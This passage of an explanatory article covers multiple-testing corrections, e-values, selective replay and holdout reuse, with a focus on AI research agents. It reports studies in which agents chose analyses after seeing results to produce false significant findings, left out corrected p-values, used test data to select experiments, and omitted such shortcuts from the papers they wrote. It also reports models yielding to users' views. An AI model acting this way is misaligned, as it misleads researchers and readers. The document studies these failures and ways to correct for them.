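Fixing the quantity to estimate probably doesn't explain why Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect of beliefs. Miao and colleagues also fixed it, and a similar gap remained.

Results also differed between models, and the effect of the personas disappeared when Gunsilius and colleagues tested two newer ones. Newer models may have learned to ignore a user's opinions, but that wouldn't make them safe in general. Claude Opus 4.7 was newer than Sonnet 4.6 and still changed most of its verdicts when asked for support. Allen and Peterson found that more recent models tended to give in to users more, though their newest models were older than Sonnet 4.6.

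OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than any of theirs in the table, so none of these percentages reliably predicts what an agent will do today. A good result on one framing is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another, as the experiment on the four null results showed. Researchers would have to repeat such tests for each new model, using the kinds of requests people actually make.

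The range of possible answers should change much more slowly, because it depends mainly on the question and the data. Of the 4,392 specifications on immigration and welfare, 71% gave a negative estimate and most of the rest gave a positive one. Even if an agent had no bias and gave its user 100 specifications with an honest summary, the user could ignore the summary and publish the specification she liked best.

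## Stricter significance thresholds and corrected p-values

Journals can compensate for hidden searches by requiring stronger evidence than a p-value below 0.05. Statisticians have developed several methods for setting the new threshold. These methods guard against different errors, and most require knowing how many tests the search included.

### Ten p-values, four corrections

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, illustrate the usual corrections with ten invented tests, all significant at the 0.05 level. The table ranks the p-values and shows the cutoff that each one has to meet:

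| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | below 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0084 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0085 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
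| 7 | 0.0128 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.0271 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.0466 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| Discoveries | | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

For ten tests, Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by ten, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. This controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false discovery. If none of the ten effects existed, each test would have a 0.5% chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passed would be at most 5%.

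Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly looser cutoffs. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The fifth p-value is just above its cutoff, so only the first four pass, even though the sixth is below its own cutoff. To see why the looser cutoffs are safe, suppose that six of the ten effects don't exist. At most four p-values, those of the real effects, can come before the smallest of the other six, so its cutoff is at most 0.05 ÷ 6. The chance that any of the six is below that is at most 5%.

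The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It starts with the largest p-value and works down until it finds one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 ÷ 10. That p-value and all the smaller ones pass. Here the largest, 0.0466, is low enough, so all ten pass. The reasoning is the same as in Chen's bound. If none of the effects existed, we would expect about 0.47 p-values of 0.0466 or less by luck. There are ten, so luck accounts for at most about 5% of them.

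This lenient result depends on the list including every test the researchers ran. If they had also run 90 tests without significant results, the cutoffs would be a tenth as high, and only three of the ten would pass.

The choice between the two kinds of control matters more in a large search. In the earlier scenario of 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, researchers who make no correction get 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones. If the tests are independent, Bonferroni's correction removes nearly all the false discoveries but leaves only about 10 true ones, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method leaves about 39 true discoveries and 2 false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg method therefore cuts the false share from 36% to about 5%, but it also loses about half of the true discoveries.

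### When tests overlap

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of any false positive however the tests are related, but both are too strict when the tests are correlated, as when an agent runs 100 closely related specifications.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to any kind of dependence by dividing each cutoff by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests this sum is 2.93, which is why six p-values pass in the last column rather than ten.

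Dependence between tests also makes an average less informative. If 100 specifications share most of their noise, dozens of them can be significant together by chance in one dataset, while most datasets produce no false discoveries. The false discovery rate, which is an average, may be 5% even though the share of false discoveries in a particular search is far higher. Some newer methods estimate how the tests are related instead of assuming the worst case. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Fithian and Lei, 2026) describes one that sets a separate cutoff for each hypothesis.

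### A hurdle of 3 for finance

Harvey, Liu and Zhu wanted a significance threshold for a whole field. They searched the leading finance, economics and accounting journals and added 63 working papers, for a total of 313 papers and 316 factors. A factor is any variable proposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others on average, so the term includes return anomalies. They counted only papers that proposed something new, and usually only one version of each idea.

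If those 316 had been the only factors anyone had tested, a new one in 2012 would have needed a t-statistic of 3.78 under Bonferroni's correction, or 2.78 under the Benjamini–Yekutieli method with a 5% false discovery rate. But researchers rarely publish factors that fail. From the pattern of published t-statistics, the team estimated that 71% of all tested factors had never been published. Including these raised the thresholds to 4.01 and 3.18. Even the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method gave 3.05, and the team settled on a minimum of about 3.

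They also explained why a factor proposed today should meet a stricter significance threshold than one from the 1980s. Researchers have probably found the easiest factors already, price history is limited, and data mining has become much cheaper. AI research assistants strengthen the last reason.

A t-statistic hurdle of 3 would be quite effective against some kinds of search. In the earlier example of an agent that tries 100 closely related specifications of every hypothesis, the hurdle lowers the share of false findings from about 68% to about 21%. It is less effective when hypotheses are implausible. If only 1% of hypotheses are true and each is tested once, the false share falls from 86% to 39%.

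### Objections to the hurdle

Nobody knows how many tests a field has run, and estimates of its false discoveries depend heavily on that number. In a second model, which allows for correlation between factors, Harvey and colleagues had to assume how many barely significant results were missing from the literature. When they assumed that half were missing and the correlation was 0.2, the model implied that 56% of all tested factors were real and that a t-statistic threshold of 2.27 would keep the false discovery rate at 5%. When they assumed that two thirds were missing, the share of real factors fell to 28% and the threshold rose to 2.76.

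These estimates fit poorly with the team's best-known conclusion that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. The team reached it by counting how many of 296 significant published factors failed to clear the new hurdles. The count was 158 under Bonferroni's correction but only 80 under the Benjamini–Yekutieli method at 5%. As with Hou and colleagues' failure rates, neither count measures the number of false discoveries.

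In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Chen and Zimmermann (2018) derived a much lower hurdle from similar data. They studied 156 published predictors and found that the predictors' returns varied more than luck could explain. They calculated that a t-statistic of 1.8 would be sufficient for predictors that had passed journal review. This is below the usual cutoff of 1.96 because a group made up mostly of real effects has few false ones to screen out.

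*What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?* (Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao, 2026) argues that researchers often misapply the existing corrections, and that a valid threshold has to allow for dependence between tests, use the correct distribution under the null hypothesis and reduce the bias from selective publication. Its method needs no assumption about the total number of tests, but it gives only a lower bound on the threshold. A result below the bound fails, while one above it could still fall short of the true threshold.

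In the Risk.net article *A fool's gold (or data) mine*, the fund manager John Alberg says that raising the hurdle for significance "doesn't seem sustainable long term", because people will keep discovering factors. This is a fair criticism of Bonferroni's correction, which gets stricter with every test. However, the t-statistic it requires rises slowly, from about 4.1 for 1,000 tests to 5.5 for a million. Hurdles based on the false discovery rate level off if the proportion of true hypotheses stays the same, but they will also rise if AI makes the average hypothesis less plausible.

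### Shrinking estimates instead of rejecting them

A threshold sorts results into those that pass and those that fail, but an investor or a doctor often needs to know how large an effect to expect. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, address this with empirical Bayes, which uses all the results of a search to estimate how much of each one is due to luck.

Suppose an agent tests thousands of signals and their t-statistics average zero with a standard deviation of 2. If none of the signals were real, the standard deviation would be about 1. Luck therefore explains about 1 of the total variance of 4, and real differences between signals explain the other 3. The best guess for each signal is its t-statistic shrunk by a quarter, so a 4 becomes a 3. If the standard deviation had been 1, luck would explain all the variance, and the best guess for every signal would be zero,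 even one with a t-statistic of 4.

Chen and Dim applied a more flexible version to 136,000 trading strategies based on accounting ratios, past returns and the letters in ticker symbols. They estimated the amount of luck separately for each type of data and each way of weighting stocks. The results of the ticker strategies looked almost exactly like pure luck, but the equally weighted accounting strategies had far more large t-statistics than luck alone would produce.

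Each year from 1983 to 2020, one study used the previous 20 years of data to pick the 1% of strategies with the best predicted return relative to risk. These strategies then earned an average of 5.7% a year, close to the 5.9% earned by 200 published strategies. The published strategies had an unfair advantage, because their authors had often seen data from part of the period.

The common corrections would have rejected most of the good trading strategies. When Chen and Dim applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli method at 1%, as Harvey and colleagues had recommended, nearly all 136,000 strategies failed, yet thousands had notable returns in later data. Benjamini and Yekutieli had described their own adjustment as "very often unneeded". A method by the statistician John Storey, which estimates the share of false hypotheses instead of assuming that all are false, identified most of the strategies that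 held up.

Choosing the strategies with the best past performance worked about as well as choosing them by empirical Bayes. Within one type of data, shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion doesn't change their order. An AI agent's ranking of signals could therefore be a good guide to what to test next, even when the effect sizes it reports are badly exaggerated.

Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for changes in the world. The top strategies earned about 8% a year up to the mid-2000s and only 2% afterwards, and the method overestimated the later returns. Shrinkage also requires the results of every test, including the failures, which Chen and Dim had because a computer ran all the tests. Most of the strategies that held up gave every stock equal weight, which exposes real investors to the drawbacks of small stocks.

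How strict a correction should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An investor who spreads money over a thousand signals can tolerate some that don't work, and would lose more by missing thousands of good ones. A hospital choosing a single drug has more reason to control the family-wise error rate.

### Tests that never stop

All these methods start from a finished list of tests, but an AI agent can keep adding to the list for months. The simplest solution is to divide up the 5% in advance, for example by using a cutoff of 0.025 for the first test, 0.0125 for the second, and half as much each time after that. The cutoffs never add up to more than 0.05, but by the tenth test the cutoff is below 0.00005.

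Methods for online control of the false discovery rate are less wasteful. Each test still uses part of a fixed allowance, but each discovery restores some of it, since one false finding matters less among many true ones. An agent could exploit this by testing things that everyone already knows to build up a large allowance, then using it to test a doubtful claim. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method has the same weakness. The p-value of 0.0466 in the table passed only because it was tested alongside nine smaller ones.

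An agent can also produce false positives by repeatedly testing a single hypothesis as data come in. If it checks for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The e-value, a measure of evidence that avoids this problem, is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

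*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains e-values as a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose you start with $1 and repeatedly bet half your money that a coin will land heads, at even odds. Each head multiplies your money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5, so if the coin is fair, you can expect to break even. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long you play. If you reject the null hypothesis when you reach $20, your false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, even if you check after every toss.

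E-values set a stricter standard for any single test. One common formula converts a p-value to an e-value by dividing 0.5 by the square root of the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and reaching 20 in one test takes a p-value of about 0.0006. But e-values from successive tests can be multiplied, so two independent results with p-values of 0.01 give 25. Multiplying can fail when the tests are related, but *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) shows that averaging is safe under any dependence, because if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average.

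*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that uses e-values to let AI agents test a broad hypothesis step by step. One agent proposes a measurable implication of the hypothesis, and another tests it on the available data. The system converts the resulting p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the earlier ones, and stops when the product is large enough or it runs out of attempts. The guarantee against false positives holds only if each test would be valid if the main hypothesis were false. For example, if a gene has no effect on a disease but both are related to age, tests that ignore age will keep adding to the evidence for an effect. An agent that tries three versions of each test and counts only the best will also inflate the evidence.

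Madras and colleagues used e-values in a search for general patterns in AI models' behaviour, such as a tendency to write summaries of famous novels that are longer than 100 words. When other language models looked for these patterns without a statistical check, between 40% and 95% of the claimed discoveries were false. The researchers then tested each candidate on new outputs and applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method for e-values, which works however the tests depend on one another. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

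Part of that loss came from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, since a higher maximum makes every cutoff stricter. The team's new method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In exchange, the agent choosing what to test next sees only a rough range for each e-value, and it can't return to a hypothesis that has reached a preset limit. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods while meeting the target. But its setting is unusually favourable, because a researcher can get new data from an AI model by asking it another question.

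### When agents look for a compelling finding

Every method so far requires valid p-values, which an agent doesn't produce if it looks at the data before choosing its analysis. To measure how much this matters, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The team asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and let them choose the outcome, the sample and the details of the regression.

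| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The agents' statistical code was sound. When the team ran Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets without effects, 4% to 6% were significant, as expected. The inflated rates came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. The agents had 18 outcomes to choose from, and 18 independent tests have a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive. To reach its 98% rate, Luna also had to make other choices, such as which participants to include.

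The request for something compelling clearly encouraged this, so the percentages don't show how often agents mislead users who ask a neutral question. But the prompt also included instructions to explain the choice and discuss how exploratory it was, and many researchers would consider it a reasonable request. The team also tested Luna on real data from three published studies, after shuffling the treatment or inventing one, and Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of those datasets.

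### Why the agents' own corrections fail

In the simulated trial, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, typically counting more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But the single p-value the agents returned for their main finding was never the corrected one. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding included the corrected value in their opening.

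Even if the corrected value moved to the first line, it would still account only for the tests the agent happened to run. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently. Gunsilius and colleagues showed this with data from the classic minimum-wage study that compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Sol counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the team reran Sol on random parts of the data, it counted from 6 to 194 specifications, and in at least a quarter of those runs it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26.

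Across all the runs, the agent reported 129 different analyses, so Sol's original list was too short to give a valid correction. It was still long enough to make the finding non-significant, because a Bonferroni correction for just 38 analyses would raise the p-value to 1.

Corrections also varied between runs that did nearly the same thing. Sol reported the same analysis for 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other 9. Whether a real finding stayed significant could depend on whether Sol made the correction.

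### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues' alternative uses a property that human researchers lack. Anyone can reset an agent, give it the same instructions and slightly different data, and see whether it makes the same choice. The team calls the method selective replay. In the minimum-wage study, it worked like this:

1. Luna analysed all 410 restaurants and chose one analysis, which suggested that the higher minimum wage had raised employment (p = 0.025).
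2. The team drew many random subsamples of 150 restaurants and ran Luna's finished code on each, without involving the agent. They sorted the subsamples into those where the p-value was at most 0.025 and those where it was higher.
3. They gave about 3,000 of these subsamples to fresh copies of Luna, with the original prompt, and recorded how often each copy chose the same analysis.

The copies chose it in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. If Luna had ignored the results, the two rates would have been about equal. The correction follows from this difference:

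corrected p-value = reported p-value × (rate of choosing the analysis when it looks this favourable ÷ overall rate of choosing it)

If the null hypothesis is true, the analysis should look this favourable in only 2.5% of datasets, so the overall rate is (0.025 × 12.6%) + (0.975 × 7.2%), or about 7.3%. Dividing 12.6% by 7.3% gives a multiplier of 1.72, which raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. This is below 0.05, but the limited number of replays left some uncertainty, and the upper end of the range was 0.052. The team's cautious version of the test therefore did not count the finding as significant.

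In the simulated trial, the multiplier was typically 19, which raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.19. Luna almost never chose its original analysis again unless that analysis looked significant. Correction reduced the share of datasets with a false finding from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trial and from 97% to 5.9% in the three real studies.

The method can also detect selection that the m-value misses. In another experiment, Luna worked for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank and had to find a compelling result about immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate", the opposite of what its client might have wanted. The result was unremarkable among the analyses that other agents had considered, with an m-value of 0.23. But Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked at least as favourable as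 in the full data. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant.

How strongly an agent selects can vary by task. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1, and it explained that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. Yet the same model had reported a significant finding in 74% of the simulated datasets that contained no effects.

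The correction misses some real effects. The team simulated a programme that raised employment. A test fixed in advance would detect the increase 79% of the time, while selective replay detected an effect in 49% of the datasets. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. Part of the loss came from agents choosing an outcome that the programme hadn't affected, and part from the limited number of replays.

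### What selective replay assumes

The method needs an agent that describes its analysis accurately and can tell whether two analyses are the same. It also assumes the chosen test would have been valid if the researcher had fixed it in advance. If New Jersey's restaurants had grown faster than Pennsylvania's for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage, the corrected p-value would be just as misleading as the original.

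The method also requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often. With a prompt as open as "find me something interesting", the agent may never repeat itself. Even in the simulated trial, none of the replays matched the original analysis in 19 of 99 cases. When that happens, the method treats the finding as not significant, which is safe but not very informative.

Another condition, that the agent selects about as strongly in small samples as in the full data, is harder to check. Effects are harder to see with 150 restaurants than with 410, so an agent might respond to a pattern in the full data that it would miss in a subsample. Running more replays would give a more precise measure of its behaviour in subsamples but wouldn't remove this difference.

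The subsamples must also consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants. The current version of the method doesn't cover time series, so researchers can't use it on the monthly returns behind most stock-market anomalies. The method reruns the same agent, so researchers have to apply it while that version of the model is still available.

The most restrictive assumption is that no human changes the prompt after seeing results. Suppose a researcher reads Luna's report, asks it to leave out restaurants that closed during the study, and keeps the new result because it looks clearer. If she replays only the final prompt, every copy of Luna will leave out those restaurants, and the multiplier may be close to 1 even though she chose the exclusion after seeing the data. To correct for that choice, the replay would also have to include the researcher's decisions.

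## Holdout data and how it wears out

A holdout is data that researchers keep out of the search and use only to test what the search found. The test stays valid however the researchers and their agents arrived at the finding, so unlike selective replay, it still works if a researcher changes the prompt after seeing results.

### The first look

In an earlier example, an agent tried 100 closely related specifications of every hypothesis, and about 68% of its findings were false. Suppose it then tests each finding once on a fresh dataset of the same size and keeps those that are significant again in the same direction. A false finding has a 2.5% chance of passing and a true one about an 80% chance, so about 6% of the findings it keeps are false.

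The second test works because the noise in the fresh data did not affect which finding was chosen. But setting data aside makes both the search and the test weaker. If the tutoring trial had held out half of its 200 pupils, the test on that half would detect a 4-point benefit only about 52% of the time, compared with 80% for the full trial.

A holdout test is fully valid only the first time. If the finding fails, the researcher may drop a control variable or ask the agent for another idea, then test again on the same holdout. Her second attempt depends on the first result. With each further test she learns more about the noise in the holdout, until she is fitting her analysis to the holdout as she would to any other data.

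### The best of many useless predictors

Imagine that an agent writes programs to predict whether the stock market will rise or fall each day, and that none of them is better than a coin toss. The agent scores each program on a holdout of 250 trading days, about a year. The average score is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points (0.5 ÷ √250). Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, uses a standard approximation for the best of N independent tries:

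expected best ≈ average + standard deviation × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72 × N))]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For 100 programs, the part in brackets is about 2.5, so the best program should score about 58%.

| Useless programs tried | Expected best score, 250-day holdout | Expected best score, 1,000-day holdout |
|---|---|---|
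| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 52% |
| 100 | 58% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 55% |

A reader who saw only the best of the 100 programs would calculate a p-value of about 0.01, but that program would be right only half the time the following year. An ordinary multiple testing correction would solve the problem if the agent had fixed its list of 100 programs in advance, but correction is much harder when the agent uses each score to decide what to try next.

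Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used a holdout to help choose variables. They generated 20,000 records, each with a random label and 10,000 random variables, and split them equally between a training set and the holdout. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set, and let them vote on each label. No method can predict a random label more than 50% of the time, but this one appeared to be right over 63% of the time in both sets.

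On its own, a typical variable among those 500 would seem to be right only about 50.6% of the time in the holdout. The vote added up 500 of these small chance advantages. The analyst couldn't detect this with the holdout because they had already used it to choose the variables.

### A holdout that can answer many questions

Dwork and colleagues also designed a holdout that analysts can safely consult many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

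1. The analyst can study the training data freely but never sees the holdout. To check a result, such as the accuracy of a predictor, she submits it to a program.
2. The program calculates the result on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which was 4 percentage points in the team's experiment, it returns the training answer. She learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
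3. If the answers differ by more, the program returns the holdout answer plus some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out the exact holdout answer by asking many slightly different questions. The method comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual records can't fit her predictor to their quirks.

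Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value in the whole population until the budget runs out, however the analyst chose her questions. Only questions on which the training data are misleading use up the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the team gave 20 of the 10,000 variables a weak link to the label, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

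The proven guarantee requires a great deal of data. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many records, and a larger budget also takes more. An analyst with a budget of 10 who wants 95% confidence that 1,000 answers are all within 5 percentage points of the truth needs about 70 million holdout records under the team's formula. If she had fixed the 1,000 questions in advance, about 2,100 would be enough. The proof covers the worst case, and the experiment worked with 10,000 records and looser settings than the proof allows, but nobody can be sure in advance how loose the settings can safely be.

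Thresholdout would be hard to use for the datasets where false discoveries are most likely. The theory assumes independent records, and six decades of stock returns amount to only about 700 months. Someone also has to restrict access to the holdout, but anyone can download NHANES. Teams that share a holdout also have to share one budget, because each team can learn from what the others publish.

### Do AI systems leave the test data alone?

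Machine learning researchers call their final holdout the test set. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate whole research projects, handle the test set. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the answers could not have appeared in the models' training text.

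To check whether the systems trained on the test data, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A legitimate method could then score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but 6 of the 40 runs scored above these limits, and 3 of those reached 100%. The systems had sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

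Both systems also used test scores to choose among their own experiments. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. When they reversed only the test scores, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 10% of trials, up from 1%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 49% of trials, up from 0%.

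This habit exaggerates results more when there are more candidates or the test set is smaller. With five useless candidates, the best one should score about 0.6 points too high on a test set of 10,000 items and nearly 6 points too high on one of 100. The experiment covered just two systems, running on models that are now old, so it shows a design flaw to look for but doesn't show how today's agents behave.

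Reviewers would struggle to spot the problem in a finished paper. When the team gave another language model only the paper and asked it to detect four kinds of flaw, including this one, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### 280 signals from one price history

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, gave an agent no holdout but recorded every proposal it made. They asked the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to invent accounting formulas that predict stock returns. It could combine 66 accounting variables using 24 operations, such as ratios and growth rates. It worked on eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, and proposed five formulas for each pair in each of seven rounds.

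The agent gave a predicted direction and an economic reason for every proposal. A fixed program tested each proposal on US stocks from 1963 to 2024, leaving out the smallest companies. The agent never saw the raw data, but after each round it received the t-statistics and other results, and had to explain what had worked before proposing more.

| Stage or test | Signals |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 280 |
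| Formula ran without errors | 270 |
| Significant in the predicted direction | 159 |
| Survived joint tests against similar signals | 38 |
| Of the 38, significant under the Benjamini–Yekutieli method at 5% | 30 |
| Of the 38, significant under Bonferroni's correction at 5% | 24 |
| Of the 38, significant in 2011–2024 alone | 16 |
| Of the 38, significant alongside the ten most similar published anomalies | 9 |
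| The same, with a t-statistic above 3 | 6 |
| Of the 38, significant alpha under a five-factor risk model | 8 |
| Of the 38, significant alpha under the rival q-factor model | 5 |

In the joint tests, the team put the successful signals for each theme pair into one regression and dropped the weakest until every remaining signal added something. They then ran each later test separately on all 38 survivors, so a signal could pass one and fail another. Their summary figure of roughly 6 to 9 survivors of the strictest tests therefore does not come from applying all the tests in sequence.

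The strongest signal in the comparison with published anomalies, with a t-statistic of 4.75, combined a company's debt with the growth of its buildings and equipment. But its alpha under the five-factor model was close to zero. Another signal, which the agent built in the last round from two of its earlier ideas, passed the factor-model tests and the comparison, and was significant in all seven periods the team examined.

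Most of the later losses from the 38 signals are weak evidence of false discoveries, because the comparisons with published anomalies and risk models mainly test whether a signal is new, as does the last of Novy-Marx and Velikov's filters. The corrections for multiple testing address luck more directly, but they covered only the 365 signals that were tested, just as the agents' own corrections in the minimum-wage study covered only the analyses that were run.

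### Why the success rate rose

The share of proposals that succeeded went from 44% in the first round to 36%, 50%, 55%, 75%, 78% and finally 70%. The agent may have learned something real about which formulas work, but its success rate would also have risen if it had learned only the noise in that one price history.

Suppose the agent finds a useless signal that has a t-statistic of 2.5 by luck. In the next round it proposes a slightly different version, and the two t-statistics have a correlation of 0.9. The new version then has about a 75% chance of being significant in the same direction on the same data, compared with 2.5% on fresh data. An agent could therefore match the success rates of the later rounds just by making small changes to lucky signals, even if none of its hypotheses were true.

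The same process can inflate the number of successes when the first signal is real. Ten versions of one true idea count as ten successes, which is partly why the joint tests cut 159 signals to 38. Liu and colleagues note that in later rounds the agent often proposed close variants of earlier successes.

Feedback also weakened the requirement to predict a direction. In one case, the agent expected companies with more profit per dollar of research spending to earn higher returns. The result was significant in the opposite direction. The agent then attributed the higher returns to high research spending and built a new signal that rewarded it. The new signal had a t-statistic of 4.90. The correction may well be sensible, but the agent had already seen from the data which direction to predict.

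The first round gives a cleaner comparison, although the prompt included the best results from an earlier search of the same data, so the round wasn't entirely blind. In that search, the team tested 99 standard signals without AI, and 34% were significant. In the first round, 15 of the agent's 34 signals (44%) were significant, and a gap that size could easily be luck.

A holdout would have distinguished between the two explanations. If the agent had learned something general, its later proposals would also have done better than its early ones on data it had never received feedback on. Liu and colleagues decided against splitting the sample because they wanted to study how the agent revises its ideas, and they describe the result as an in-sample search. The 16 signals that were significant in 2011–2024 do not substitute for a holdout, because the agent's feedback included those years. The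 other 22 are not necessarily false, since a real pattern can fade or miss significance in such a short period.

### A search with a real holdout

Gencay ran a similar experiment with a holdout. A GPT-4.1 agent composed 100 trading strategies for large US stocks and saw only their results for 2017–2021. The system logged every trial and kept the data for 2022–2025 out of the search.

The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio (average return above cash divided by the volatility of returns) of 1.69 during the search, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. Given the number of trials and how widely their results varied, the expected best from luck alone was 1.21. The strategy beat this, but not by enough to pass the test at the usual 5% level. In the holdout, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over four years, compared with 40.8% for holding all the stocks.

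In a repeat with Claude Sonnet 5, the best Sharpe ratio also fell, from 0.44 to −0.33. Making money in a holdout doesn't prove that a strategy works either. In another of Gencay's tests, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over a nine-year holdout.

A four-year holdout is too short to prove that the best strategy was worthless, since the confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, about what holding the stocks gave in those years, would need roughly 11 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A holdout long enough to settle the question would take up much of the history researchers want to search.

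A holdout also can't detect a leak that affects both the search data and the holdout data. Gencay planted a strategy that used each stock's return a day early. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the holdout, and easily passed the correction for multiple trials.

Real leaks are harder to see. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a rule that buys a stock after good headlines and sells it short after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when he used the exact time of publication and traded at the next opening price. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded on news before it was published.

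### When the model has already read the holdout

Look-ahead bias is the use of information that was not available at the time. Language models add a new source of it, because they may have learned what happened next from their training data, even if every document in the prompt has the right date.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tested how well Llama 3.3 70B recalls past share price moves. Given only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, the model had to recall whether the share price rose or fell that day, or answer "unknown". On 29 July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan. For that date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. On average, its tendency to name a direction dropped almost to zero for dates after its training cutoff, when its training text ends.

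The team then repeated a popular exercise in which a model reads a headline and predicts the next day's return. The predictions were more informative where the model's recall was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall measure went with an effect about 32% larger, or 12% larger when the model predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls. Neither pattern was significant after the training cutoff, as one would expect if memory caused them. But this check is weak, because the model recalled so little after the cutoff that the recall measure hardly varied.

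Two papers give some idea of how much memory can add. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models trained only on text from before a given date. In one comparison, a model with access to later text raised a portfolio's average return by about a sixth and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. Look-ahead bias inflated that result but didn't account for most of it. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that five trading agents built on GPT-4o all did significantly worse in late 2024, after the model's cutoff, than in mid-2021. Market conditions were similar in the two periods, but other differences could explain part of the drop.

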